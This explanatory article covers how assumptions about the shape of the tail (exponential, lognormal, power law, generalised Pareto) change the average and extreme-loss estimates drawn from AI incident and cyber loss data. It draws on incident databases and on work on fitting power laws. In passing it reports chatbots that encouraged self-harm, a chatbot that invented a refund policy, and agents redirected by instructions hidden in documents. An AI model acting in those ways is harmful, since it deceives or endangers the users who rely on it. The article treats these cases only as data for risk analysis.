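# How tail-shape assumptions change conclusions drawn from AI incident severity data

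## What incident records contain and why the largest events matter

AI incident severity data record how much harm AI systems caused in each incident. Researchers, insurers and regulators use them to estimate the harm to expect in an average year and the size of a rare disaster. Most recorded events are small and a few are very large, so both estimates depend heavily on the largest events. There are no records of events larger than the largest so far, so analysts have to assume how quickly the probability of such events falls as severity increases. Different assumptions applied to the same records can produce estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

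### What counts as an AI incident

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of one. People who collect AI cases use "incident" for harm that happened and, in some collections, for harm that nearly happened.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of AI incidents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The database's editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but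 one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a different definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". Legislation is narrower still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and mostly concerns death, bodily injury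 and catastrophic risk.

The rules for which incidents to include affect the statistics before anyone fits a curve. A collection that includes near misses will contain many events with no loss, while one limited to "serious incidents" will contain only the upper part of the severity range, so their averages are not comparable.

Four sources recur in research on AI harm:

- The AIID, whose editors attach news and other reports to a single record for each event.
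- The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which builds on the AIID. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, language models classify 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, the last on a scale from 1 to 5.
- The OECD's monitor, which is automated. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the relevant events into incidents and hazards. The OECD accepts that these are probably only a subset of what happens.
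- AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, an independent repository that began as a private project in June 2019, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry.

The total number of recorded AI incidents varies between studies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) has 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with each repository's entries counted separately. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicates across the same three sources and screened the OECD material for actual harm. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

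Entries also vary in how much harm they represent. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives as examples the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error and a market "flash crash" in which billions of dollars changed hands. An entry can also combine many cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. Twelve entries matched for 2025. Six described individual cases, yet a language model estimated the combined harm count at between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of it, one of them drawn from an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The largest "incident" in the data therefore depends on whether an editor records such a statement as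 one event, as thousands, or not at all.

### Cyber losses as a stand-in

AI incident records seldom include a dollar figure. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools on a user's behalf. They included a field for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few records had an entry. Insurance claims, the usual source of loss figures, are not yet systematically available for AI agents (*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, 2026).

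Analysts therefore turn to cyber incidents, such as data breaches, ransomware and large software outages, which have a longer record. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 events of at least $1 billion over 30 years and on insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, with losses measured in dollars. Cyber and AI incidents also share some causes, since attackers exploit weak permissions in both and many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance whose lead author works for an AI underwriting firm.

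The same report gives reasons to doubt the comparison. An attacker can redirect an AI agent with ordinary sentences hidden in a document, which has no close equivalent in conventional security software. Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but their weaknesses don't all change on the same day, as those of AI agents can when a provider replaces a model. Trout and colleagues also expect loss data to go stale in months rather than years because the technology changes fast. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. Beyond the report's reasons, much recorded AI harm, such as wrongful arrest or discrimination, has no counterpart in cyber insurance claims.

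Cyber records are also incomplete, because insurers long kept their claims data private and disclosure laws influence which breaches become public. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cautiously uses cyber losses only to anchor the size of a loss, not to estimate how often AI agents fail. But even if cyber data show what a typical software failure costs, they may not show whether the largest AI losses become rarer with size at the same rate as the largest cyber losses.

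### How often and how bad

Two separate quantities determine how much harm a year brings. Frequency is the number of incidents per year in some stated population, for instance all companies in a country that use AI agents. Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, whether in dollars, people affected, records lost or points on a rating scale. If the number of incidents in a year does not depend on their sizes, then

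expected annual harm = expected number of incidents per year × mean severity.

Twenty incidents a year with a mean severity of $50,000 give an expected annual harm of $1 million, and so does one incident every ten years with a mean severity of $10 million. The formula holds even if a shared fault makes several losses large at once, although such a fault makes a ruinous year more likely. Expected annual harm is an average and doesn't measure how far a particular year may differ from it.

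Incident counts alone are a poor guide to either factor. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a rising count can reflect changes in the willingness of journalists and others to report incidents, the amount of AI in use, and the rate of harm per use. News sources also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones.

The frequency and mean severity of incidents can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents involving advanced AI with an index of its use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, which implies that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy and the series short. They also argue that the worst single losses grew over a similar period. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar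 company was suing Google over AI search results that it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A fivefold rise in mean severity would cancel the 80% fall in frequency, and a single loss can be large enough to cause such a rise.

### Ten invented losses

Suppose that ten incidents occur over five years, with these losses:

$10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $70,000, $100,000, $180,000, $500,000 and $9 million.

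The numbers are made up for illustration. The losses total $10 million, and the last incident accounts for 90% of that. The median, the value with half the losses below it and half above, is $60,000, midway between $50,000 and $70,000. The mean, the total divided by the number of incidents, is $1 million. No incident cost close to the mean, since nine cost at most half of it and the last cost nine times as much.

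Removing the $9 million loss lowers the median only from $60,000 to $50,000, but it lowers the mean from $1 million to about $111,000. If that loss had instead been $49 million, the median would have stayed at $60,000 and the mean would have risen to $5 million. This is the fivefold rise in severity, and it comes from changing only one of the ten incidents. The median describes a typical incident well, but expected annual harm depends on the mean. With two incidents a year and a mean loss of $1 million, expected annual harm is $2 million.

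The survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), gives the probability that the severity X of a randomly drawn incident is greater than x. The simplest estimate of S(x) is the share of recorded losses above x.

| Size x | Recorded losses above x | Estimated S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| $100,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| $500,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $5 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| $9 million | 0 | 0 |

The tail is the part of the distribution that describes the largest events, and the body is the rest, where most incidents lie. The table covers the body reasonably well, but its only loss above $500,000 is the one at $9 million. The estimated probability of a larger loss therefore stays at 0.1 from $500,000 to just under $9 million, then drops to zero at $9 million. That zero is not credible, because it reflects only the absence of a larger loss among ten incidents.

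An extreme quantile is the loss that only a small share of incidents exceed. If that share is 1 in 1,000, the quantile is the size x at which S(x) = 0.001. Ten recorded losses are too few to locate it. Ten thousand would give a better estimate, because about ten of them would be expected to exceed it.

The return period of a loss is the average number of years between events of at least that size. With λ incidents a year, the return period of a loss above x is 1 / (λ × S(x)). At two incidents a year, a loss above $5 million has an estimated return period of 1 / (2 × 0.1), or five years. The 1-in-1,000 loss has a return period of 500 years, but this is an average, and the loss could come much sooner. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one such loss in any given decade is about 2%. If wider use of AI raised the frequency to 200 incidents a year and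 severity stayed the same, losses of that size would come every five years on average.

The estimated mean also depends heavily on which incidents happen to be sampled. Suppose the ten losses match the true distribution exactly, so that one incident in ten costs $9 million. A new sample of ten incidents would then have about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of containing no such loss. In that case, even a careful analyst would report a mean of around $111,000, about a ninth of the true value.

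### Decisions that depend on the tail

That error can reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $300,000 a year and prevents half of the $9 million losses. At two incidents a year, it saves $900,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. The unlucky analyst estimates the expected annual harm from all incidents at about $222,000 and rejects the safeguard, because even preventing every incident would save less than it costs.

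Insurers need to estimate both the mean loss, which premiums have to cover, and something close to an extreme quantile, which capital reserves have to cover. Trout and colleagues note that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require a much larger reserve. If a single loss can exceed everything else the insurer covers, selling more policies no longer spreads the risk. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that.

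An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also focused on the largest events. Sidhu and colleagues report that it tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage. The final version dropped those thresholds, but anyone considering a similar rule would want to know how often AI systems are likely to cross them. They could not find that out by counting incidents in a database made up mostly of much smaller events.

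Competent estimates can differ widely when there is little experience to go on, as they did for nuclear power. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one incident every 4 years on average, or one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude, which is encouraging about expert judgement, but the operating record in the 1970s was too short to show which estimate was closer.

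Nearly all recorded AI incidents lie in the body of the severity distribution, but the most consequential decisions depend on the tail, where observations are few or absent. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the recorded losses, usually an exponential, a lognormal or a power law, and extend it to larger ones. The questions are how much the estimated average harm, or the estimated size of a rare disaster, changes when one defensible curve replaces another, and whether the existing records give any good reason to choose between them.

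## Three curves that agree on ordinary losses and disagree on extreme ones

Suppose that half of all incidents cost less than $1 million and one in ten costs more than $10 million. A lognormal and a power law can both match those two facts exactly, and an exponential can match the second. But 1 in 1,000 incidents costs more than about $30 million under the exponential, $258 million under the lognormal and $7.3 billion under the power law. These thresholds differ because each curve has a different formula for the survival function S(x), the probability that an incident costs more than x.

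| Curve | S(x) | Mean | Loss exceeded by a share p of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−x/m) | m | m × ln(1/p) |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | e^(μ + σ²/2) | e^(μ + σz) |
| Power law | (u/x)^α, for x ≥ u | αu/(α − 1) if α > 1, otherwise infinite | u × p^(−1/α) |

The exponential has a single parameter, its mean m. In the lognormal, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss, and the median is e^μ. Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below y, and z is the value it exceeds with probability p. In the power law, u is the threshold, the smallest loss the curve covers, and α is the tail index. Physicists often give the exponent of the density instead, which is α + 1, so *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts the boundary between finite and infinite means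 at an exponent of 2, where the tail index is 1.

### Processes that produce each curve

The waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment follows an exponential distribution. The standard example is the time until a radioactive atom decays. A loss follows the same distribution if it grows at a constant rate until such an event stops it. If a faulty AI agent costs its owner $5,000 an hour, and the owner is equally likely to notice the fault in each hour that it continues, the total loss is exponentially distributed.

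A lognormal tends to appear when many independent factors multiply. The cost of a leak might be the number of customers, times the share whose records were leaked, times the cost per record, and so on. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve. Mitzenmacher (2001), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, gives the example of an organism that grows or shrinks by a random percentage at each step.

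A power law can arise when harm grows in proportion to its current size until something stops it at a random time. Suppose the harm starts at u and grows at rate g, so it reaches u × e^(gt) after t hours. Suppose also that people stop it at a constant rate d, so it lasts longer than t hours with probability e^(−dt). The harm exceeds x only if it lasts longer than ln(x/u)/g hours, which gives S(x) = (u/x)^(d/g). The tail index is d/g, which is 1 or less when the growth rate is at least as high as the stopping rate. This case differs from the faulty agent only in that the damage compounds instead of adding up at $5,000 an hour.

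Cascades work similarly. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, model an accident that meets a series of safety barriers. At each barrier, it either stops or, with a fixed probability, continues and multiplies the damage. If the accident continues one time in five and each stage makes the damage ten times larger, the tail index is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.70.

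The way networks grow can also produce power laws. If new customers choose each supplier with probability proportional to the number of customers it already has, the number of customers per supplier comes to follow a power law. So does the number of people affected when a randomly chosen supplier fails. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* applies this "rich-get-richer" process to cities, citations and web links. A power law can still have a finite mean. In the original version of the process, which Udny Yule devised to explain the number of species in a genus, the tail index is always above 1, so the mean is finite.

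Knowing roughly how harm arises may not settle which curve to use, because small changes to a process can turn a lognormal into a power law. Mitzenmacher describes a model in which a person's income doubles with probability one third and halves with probability two thirds at each step. Without a minimum income, the model yields a lognormal. With one, it yields a power law with a tail index of 1. A multiplying process can also produce a power law if it stops after a random number of steps rather than a fixed number. An analyst who knows that AI losses result from multiplied factors would therefore also need to know whether losses have a minimum and when the process stops to choose between the two curves.

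### One example, three tails

The following comparison is our own calculation from invented inputs, not an estimate from incident data. All three curves have a 90th percentile of $10 million, and the lognormal and the power law also share a median of $1 million.

The exponential has only one parameter, its mean m, so it can match the 90th percentile of $10 million but not also the median of $1 million. Setting m × ln 10 equal to $10 million gives a mean of $4.3 million and a median, m × ln 2, of $3.0 million. For the lognormal, the 90th percentile is e^(1.28σ) times the median. This factor must be 10, so σ is about 1.80. For the power law, the probability of a larger loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the size rises from $1 million to $10 million, so 10^α = 5 and α is about 0.70. The threshold u is then about $371,000.

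| | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 90th percentile | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99th percentile | $20 million | $65 million | $270 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $30 million | $258 million | $7.3 billion |
| Mean | $4.3 million | $5.0 million | infinite |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | 10^−100 | about 6 in 100,000 | 4 in 1,000 |

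Each row after the 90th percentile shows a loss ten times rarer than the row before. Each such step adds $10 million to the loss under the exponential and multiplies it by about 27 under the power law. Under the lognormal, the multiplier shrinks with each step, from 6.5 between the 90th and 99th percentiles to 3.9 between the 99th and 99.9th.

At two incidents a year, the rate in the earlier example, a loss above $1 billion has a return period of 125 years under the power law and about 8,300 years under the lognormal. Under the exponential, the return period is around 10^99 years, so such a loss is effectively impossible. A regulator who sets a reporting threshold at $1 billion would expect a loss to exceed it within a few generations under the power law and never under the exponential, although the two curves have the same 90th percentile.

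A tail index of 0.70 is low but plausible. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates, including 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accident losses and cyber losses, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business. These estimates should be treated with some caution. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that recent work has questioned how common power laws are and called for better statistical tests. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), which relies on such models, concedes that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from one.

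Nuclear safety models have underestimated extreme losses because they implied too thin a tail. Sornette and colleagues compared the losses that engineers' models predicted with a database of 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009. The recorded losses followed a power law with a tail index of about 0.7, a much thicker tail than the models implied, and events costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the models predicted. The rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl accident, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in the distribution of losses per incident. With 99 events, the test could have missed a moderate change.

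### What an infinite mean does and does not imply

A quantity with an infinite mean is easy to produce. Chen and Wang give the reciprocal of a random number between 0 and 1 as an example. It exceeds 10 one time in ten, 100 one time in a hundred, and so on, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. Every value is finite, and so is the average of any number of them, but the average does not converge to a fixed value as more values are included.

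In the example with α = 0.70, the largest of n losses is typically near the loss that 1 in n incidents exceeds: roughly $270 million among 100 incidents, $7.3 billion among 1,000 and $196 billion among 10,000. That one loss adds $2.7 million, $7.3 million and $19.6 million to the respective averages, so collecting more data tends to raise the estimate. Under the lognormal, the largest loss adds less as incidents accumulate, from about $650,000 among 100 incidents to $258,000 among 1,000, and the average converges on $5.0 million.

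A single loss can dominate the average in real data. *Cyber loss model risk translates to premium mispricing and risk sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) lists 668 cyber losses in the information sector, with a median of $37,740, a mean of about $12 million and a maximum of $5 billion. The largest loss makes up about 62% of the total. We would expect this concentration under an infinite-mean power law, but a sufficiently wide lognormal could also produce it.

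There is only a finite amount of money to lose, so an infinite mean does not imply that an infinite loss can happen, or that society should pay any price to prevent the next incident. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) calls such a mean "apparently" infinite because, if the true upper limit lies far beyond the largest recorded loss, the data look the same with or without the limit. The true mean is finite, but it depends on that limit, so it cannot be determined from the recorded losses alone.

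Sharing losses can also increase risk when the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang report that for independent power-law losses with a tail index of 1 or less, holding small shares of many losses, as insurers normally do to reduce risk, makes a large total loss more likely. Suppose two insurers each face one loss from the example and agree to split both equally. Half of a loss exceeds some large amount x only if the whole loss exceeds 2x, which is 0.62 times as likely as exceeding x. But each insurer now holds two halves, either of which could exceed x, so its chance of losing more than x rises by a factor of about 1.23. A cap on losses, such as a policy limit, weakens this result, because an insurer with two half shares cannot lose close to the cap unless both losses are very large.

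### The capped mean

If an analyst counts every loss above some maximum c as exactly c, the mean becomes finite. It equals the area under the survival function from 0 to c. For the power law, S(x) is 1 up to the threshold u, which contributes an area of u, and (u/x)^α beyond it. Integrating the second part gives

capped mean = u + u^α × (c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (1 − α), for α other than 1.

When α is below 1 and c is much larger than u, the c^(1−α) term dominates. In the example, 10^(1−α) = 10/5 = 2, so each tenfold rise in the cap roughly doubles the capped mean.

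| Cap on a single loss | Capped mean, power law | Capped mean, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $12 million | $5.0 million |
| $10 billion | $26 million | $5.0 million |
| $100 billion | $52 million | $5.0 million |
| $1 trillion | $105 million | $5.0 million |

Even a $1 billion cap on losses lowers the lognormal's mean by less than 1%, so the choice of cap hardly matters for that curve. The power law's mean depends heavily on the cap. With the same data and two incidents a year, the power law gives an expected annual harm of $25 million if losses are capped at $1 billion and $211 million if they are capped at $1 trillion, more than eight times as much.

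The mean also depends on how losses above the cap are treated. Taleb and Cirillo describe two common methods. One counts these losses at the maximum, as above. The other, truncation, treats them as impossible and spreads their probability over the smaller losses. With a maximum of $1 billion, truncation lowers the mean in the example from $12.4 million to about $8.5 million. Counting losses at the maximum makes sense for an insurer, which still pays the policy limit when the customer loses more. Truncation suits a physical or economic limit that the loss itself can't exceed. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a third method, a smooth transformation that leaves ordinary losses almost unchanged and bends the tail only near the limit.

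### Why the data rarely decide

A decent sample may not show which curve is right, even though the curves differ so much. The exponential is often easy to reject, because under it a single loss of $100 million would have a probability of 10^−10 in the example. Telling the lognormal from the power law is much harder.

Among 100 incidents, the expected number of losses above $65 million is 1 under the lognormal and 2.7 under the power law. Chance can easily hide that difference. An analyst who chose the power law after seeing two or more such losses, and the lognormal otherwise, would be wrong about 25% of the time if the power law were true and about 26% of the time if the lognormal were true. A loss above $1 billion would be much stronger evidence for the power law, which makes such a loss about 66 times as likely as the lognormal does. But even if the power law is true, there is a two-in-three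 chance that 100 incidents will include no loss that large.

In the example, 29% of lognormal losses fall below $371,000, and no power-law losses do. This difference could help distinguish the two curves if the power law covered the whole range of losses, but analysts usually apply it only above a threshold and use another curve for the rest. If the threshold is $10 million, only about ten of the 100 incidents help much in determining the shape of the tail.

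A plot doesn't help much either. On log-log axes, the survival function of a power law is a straight line with slope −α, and that of a lognormal bends downwards. Mitzenmacher points out that if σ is large, the bend may be too gradual to see over several orders of magnitude. In the example, the slope of the lognormal corresponds to a tail index of 0.98 at the 90th percentile, 1.5 at the 99th and 1.9 at the 99.9th. Someone who looked only at losses near $10 million could reasonably mistake the lognormal for a power law with a tail index close to 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite.

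In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic scales, and at that sample size their statistical test did not, on average, reject the power law for any of them. The test did reject the power law for the lognormal and exponential data once the samples were large enough.

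The sample size needed to tell the curves apart depends on what the analyst already knows. With 1,000 incidents, the two curves in the example would predict 10 and 27 losses above $65 million, a difference large enough that chance would seldom hide it. But this comparison assumes that the parameters are known. If they aren't, the analyst could also consider a lognormal with a larger σ, which would predict a number closer to the power law's and so make the two curves harder to tell apart. Heyde and Kou (2004) conclude that distinguishing exponential-type tails from power-type tails takes particularly large samples. The process that produces the incidents must also stay much the same while they accumulate, which is doubtful for AI if loss data become outdated within months, as Trout and colleagues expect.

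### Expected shortfall

A quantile shows where the worst losses begin but not how much larger they get. Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond a quantile, for example the average of the worst 1% of losses. It equals the quantile plus the average amount by which those losses exceed it.

For the worst 1% in the example, expected shortfall is $24 million under the exponential, slightly more than the 99th percentile of $20 million. Under the lognormal it is about $150 million, more than twice the 99th percentile. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) gives expected shortfall for a power law with α above 1 as α/(α − 1) times the quantile. That is three times the quantile if α is 1.5 and eleven times if α is 1.1, so when the tail index α is near 1, a small error in it changes expected shortfall a lot. If α is 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite.

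Capping losses again makes the expected shortfall finite, but its value depends heavily on the cap. With α = 0.70, the expected shortfall of the worst 1% is about $700 million if losses are capped at $1 billion and about $10 billion if they are capped at $1 trillion. With the $1 trillion cap, the worst 1% of incidents account for 95% of the capped mean. The 99th percentile is $270 million with either cap. This is a reason to report quantiles when the mean may be infinite, although a quantile far beyond the data still depends on the choice of curve.

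### Curves in between

The three curves are not the only options. The generalised Pareto distribution covers a whole range of tails with one formula. It describes the excess y, the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold u:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with tail index 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −β/ξ.

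Its popularity rests on what Charpentier and Flachaire call the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For a large class of distributions, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a generalised Pareto as the threshold rises. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a family of curves in advance, but the theorem doesn't give the value of ξ. A threshold low enough to leave plenty of data may also be too low for the approximation to hold.

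In this example, the 99.9th percentile depends heavily on ξ. With a threshold of $10 million and β at $14.3 million, a ξ of 1.43 reproduces the power law exactly, including its 99.9th percentile of $7.3 billion. Lowering ξ to 0.5 and leaving β unchanged reduces that percentile to about $268 million, close to the lognormal's $258 million. At ξ = 0 it is $76 million. The analyst now chooses a single number instead of a family of curves, but must still estimate it from the few losses above the threshold.

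A power law with a cut-off is another intermediate case. Its density is proportional to x^(−α−1) × e^(−x/θ). It is almost indistinguishable from a pure power law well below the cut-off scale θ and falls about as fast as an exponential well above it, so its mean is always finite. A gradual cut-off may be more realistic than a hard cap, since a cascade that has already reached most of a network gradually runs out of new victims.

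Research on epidemics shows how much the form of the cut-off can matter. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) treats historical death tolls as apparently infinite-mean but limited, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. In *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, Corral (2020) used that paper's tail index of 0.617 to calculate the average toll of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths under different assumptions about how the tail ends. The average was 2.6 million deaths with an exponential cut-off at a hundredth of the world population, and 16 million with one at the full population. It was 17.9 million with truncation at the world population, and 25.7 million with the smooth transformation that Cirillo and Taleb prefer.

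Corral argues that calculating the mean is pointless because θ, the scale at which the power law breaks down, appears to lie above the largest recorded epidemic and so can't be estimated from the records. This goes too far for an insurer, who has to charge some premium and can at least limit its losses in the policy. Society as a whole has no contract that limits its losses, and with a tail index of 0.70, every tenfold error in θ changes the estimated mean by a factor of about two.

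## Data breaches: how a tail is fitted and tested

Researchers have studied the tail of data breach severity for longer than the tails of most other cyber incidents. They measure severity as the number of personal records exposed, such as card numbers or medical files, so they don't have to estimate the harm in money first. They have reached three different conclusions from overlapping lists of breaches: severity follows a power law with an infinite mean, a lognormal that did not change in ten years, or a power law with an upper limit and a tail that is getting heavier. Much of the disagreement comes from choices every analyst must make when fitting a tail.

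In a widely used procedure from Clauset and colleagues, the analyst estimates a threshold and a tail index, tests whether a power law is a plausible fit, and then compares the power law with other curves. Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the density, so the tail indices below are their figures minus 1.

### Threshold and tail index

The first step is to choose the threshold u. Setting it too low biases α by including ordinary incidents, and setting it too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues simulated data that followed a power law only above 100. Their estimates of α became inaccurate quickly as the assumed threshold fell below 100 but slowly as it rose above 100, so erring on the high side is safer.

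For the k incidents above u, with sizes x₁ to x_k, the maximum likelihood estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sizes most probable:

α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

Statisticians also call this formula the Hill estimator. In the earlier example of ten invented losses, five exceed $50,000. They are 1.4, 2, 3.6, 10 and 180 times that threshold, and the logarithms of these ratios add up to 9.8, so α is 5/9.8, or 0.51. Because the formula uses logarithms, a single huge loss affects α much less than it affects the mean. If the largest loss had been $49 million instead of $9 million, the mean would have been five times as high, but α would only have fallen to 0.43. Five losses are still far too few, since the standard error of α (the typical size of its sampling error) is about α/√k, or 0.23 here. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50.

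To choose u, they try many candidate thresholds, estimate α for each, and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the observed data (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. Other analysts plot α against the threshold and look for a flat stretch, or take the largest 10% of observations, but both methods involve more judgement.

The gap is a poor guide to the far tail. Both survival functions are close to zero there, so the gap is small even if the fitted curve is badly wrong. It mostly reflects the fit just above the threshold, where most of the data lie. Clauset and colleagues tried a version that gives the extremes more weight and got very similar results.

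Uncertainty about the threshold also makes α less certain than the formula α/√k implies. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole estimate on many resampled versions of the data. For US power blackouts, they estimated a tail index of 1.3 from the 59 events above a threshold of 230,000 customers. The formula gives a standard error of 0.17, but they report an uncertainty of 0.3.

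### Why a straight line is not enough

Many researchers used to draw a histogram on log-log axes, fit a straight line and estimate the exponent from its slope. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50. Straight-line fits to the histogram gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the width of the bars, so an analyst who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the mean was infinite. The standard errors of these fits were small and did not reveal the error. Lines fitted to the survival function of the same data gave much closer estimates, 1.48 and 1.49. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* describes a similar experiment, in which line-fitting again tended to produce wrong exponents and maximum likelihood was more robust.

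Small lognormal and exponential samples can look just as straight as power-law samples when plotted, so even a correct slope would not show that the data follow a power law.

### An interval on both sides of 1

Suppose 50 breaches exceed the threshold and the estimate of α is 1.1. The standard error is 1.1/√50, or about 0.16, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.8 to 1.4. The mean is infinite at the lower end of the interval and finite at the upper end, so we cannot tell from these data whether the mean is finite.

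| Tail index | Mean, as a multiple of the threshold | Size that 1 in 1,000 of these breaches exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite | 5,600 times the threshold |
| 1.1 | 11 | 530 times the threshold |
| 1.4 | 3.5 | 140 times the threshold |

If the estimate stayed at 1.1, the interval would exclude 1 only with about 460 or more breaches above the threshold. The interval also leaves out any doubt about whether the power law is the right curve and the threshold is correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

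### Testing the fit and comparing curves

The formula for α produces a value even when the data do not follow a power law, so the second step is to test the fit against simulated data. Clauset and colleagues generate thousands of artificial datasets, each with as many observations as the real one. They draw values below the threshold at random from the real data and all other values from the fitted power law. They then fit a new power law to each artificial dataset and measure the gap between the dataset and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger gap than the real one. If it is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law.

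Refitting the curve to each artificial dataset is essential because a curve fitted to a dataset usually lies closer to it than the true curve does. Standard statistical tables assume a curve fixed in advance, so comparing the real gap with them makes the fit look better than it is.

A high p-value only means that the power law is plausible, and another curve may fit equally well. In the third step, the analyst calculates how probable the data are under each of two curves and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The sign of the result shows which curve fits better, and a low second p-value means that chance could not easily have produced that sign. When neither curve clearly fits better, the analyst should say so.

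That is a common outcome. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, from wars to book sales. The power law was plausible for 17, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of files sent over the web.

### What peaks over threshold adds

The procedure above starts with a power law and tests whether it fits. The peaks-over-threshold method fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses above u and estimates the shape ξ from the data. A negative ξ means that breach size has an upper limit, so the analyst can test for a limit instead of assuming there is none.

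This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. In the example with 50 breaches, a tail index of 1.1 corresponds to a ξ of 0.91, and the usual large-sample standard error for ξ, (1 + ξ)/√k, is 0.27. By our calculation, the 95% interval for the tail index runs from about 0.7 to 2.6, much wider than 0.8 to 1.4. A maximum estimated this way also depends on the largest incidents in the data.

### Three readings of breach sizes

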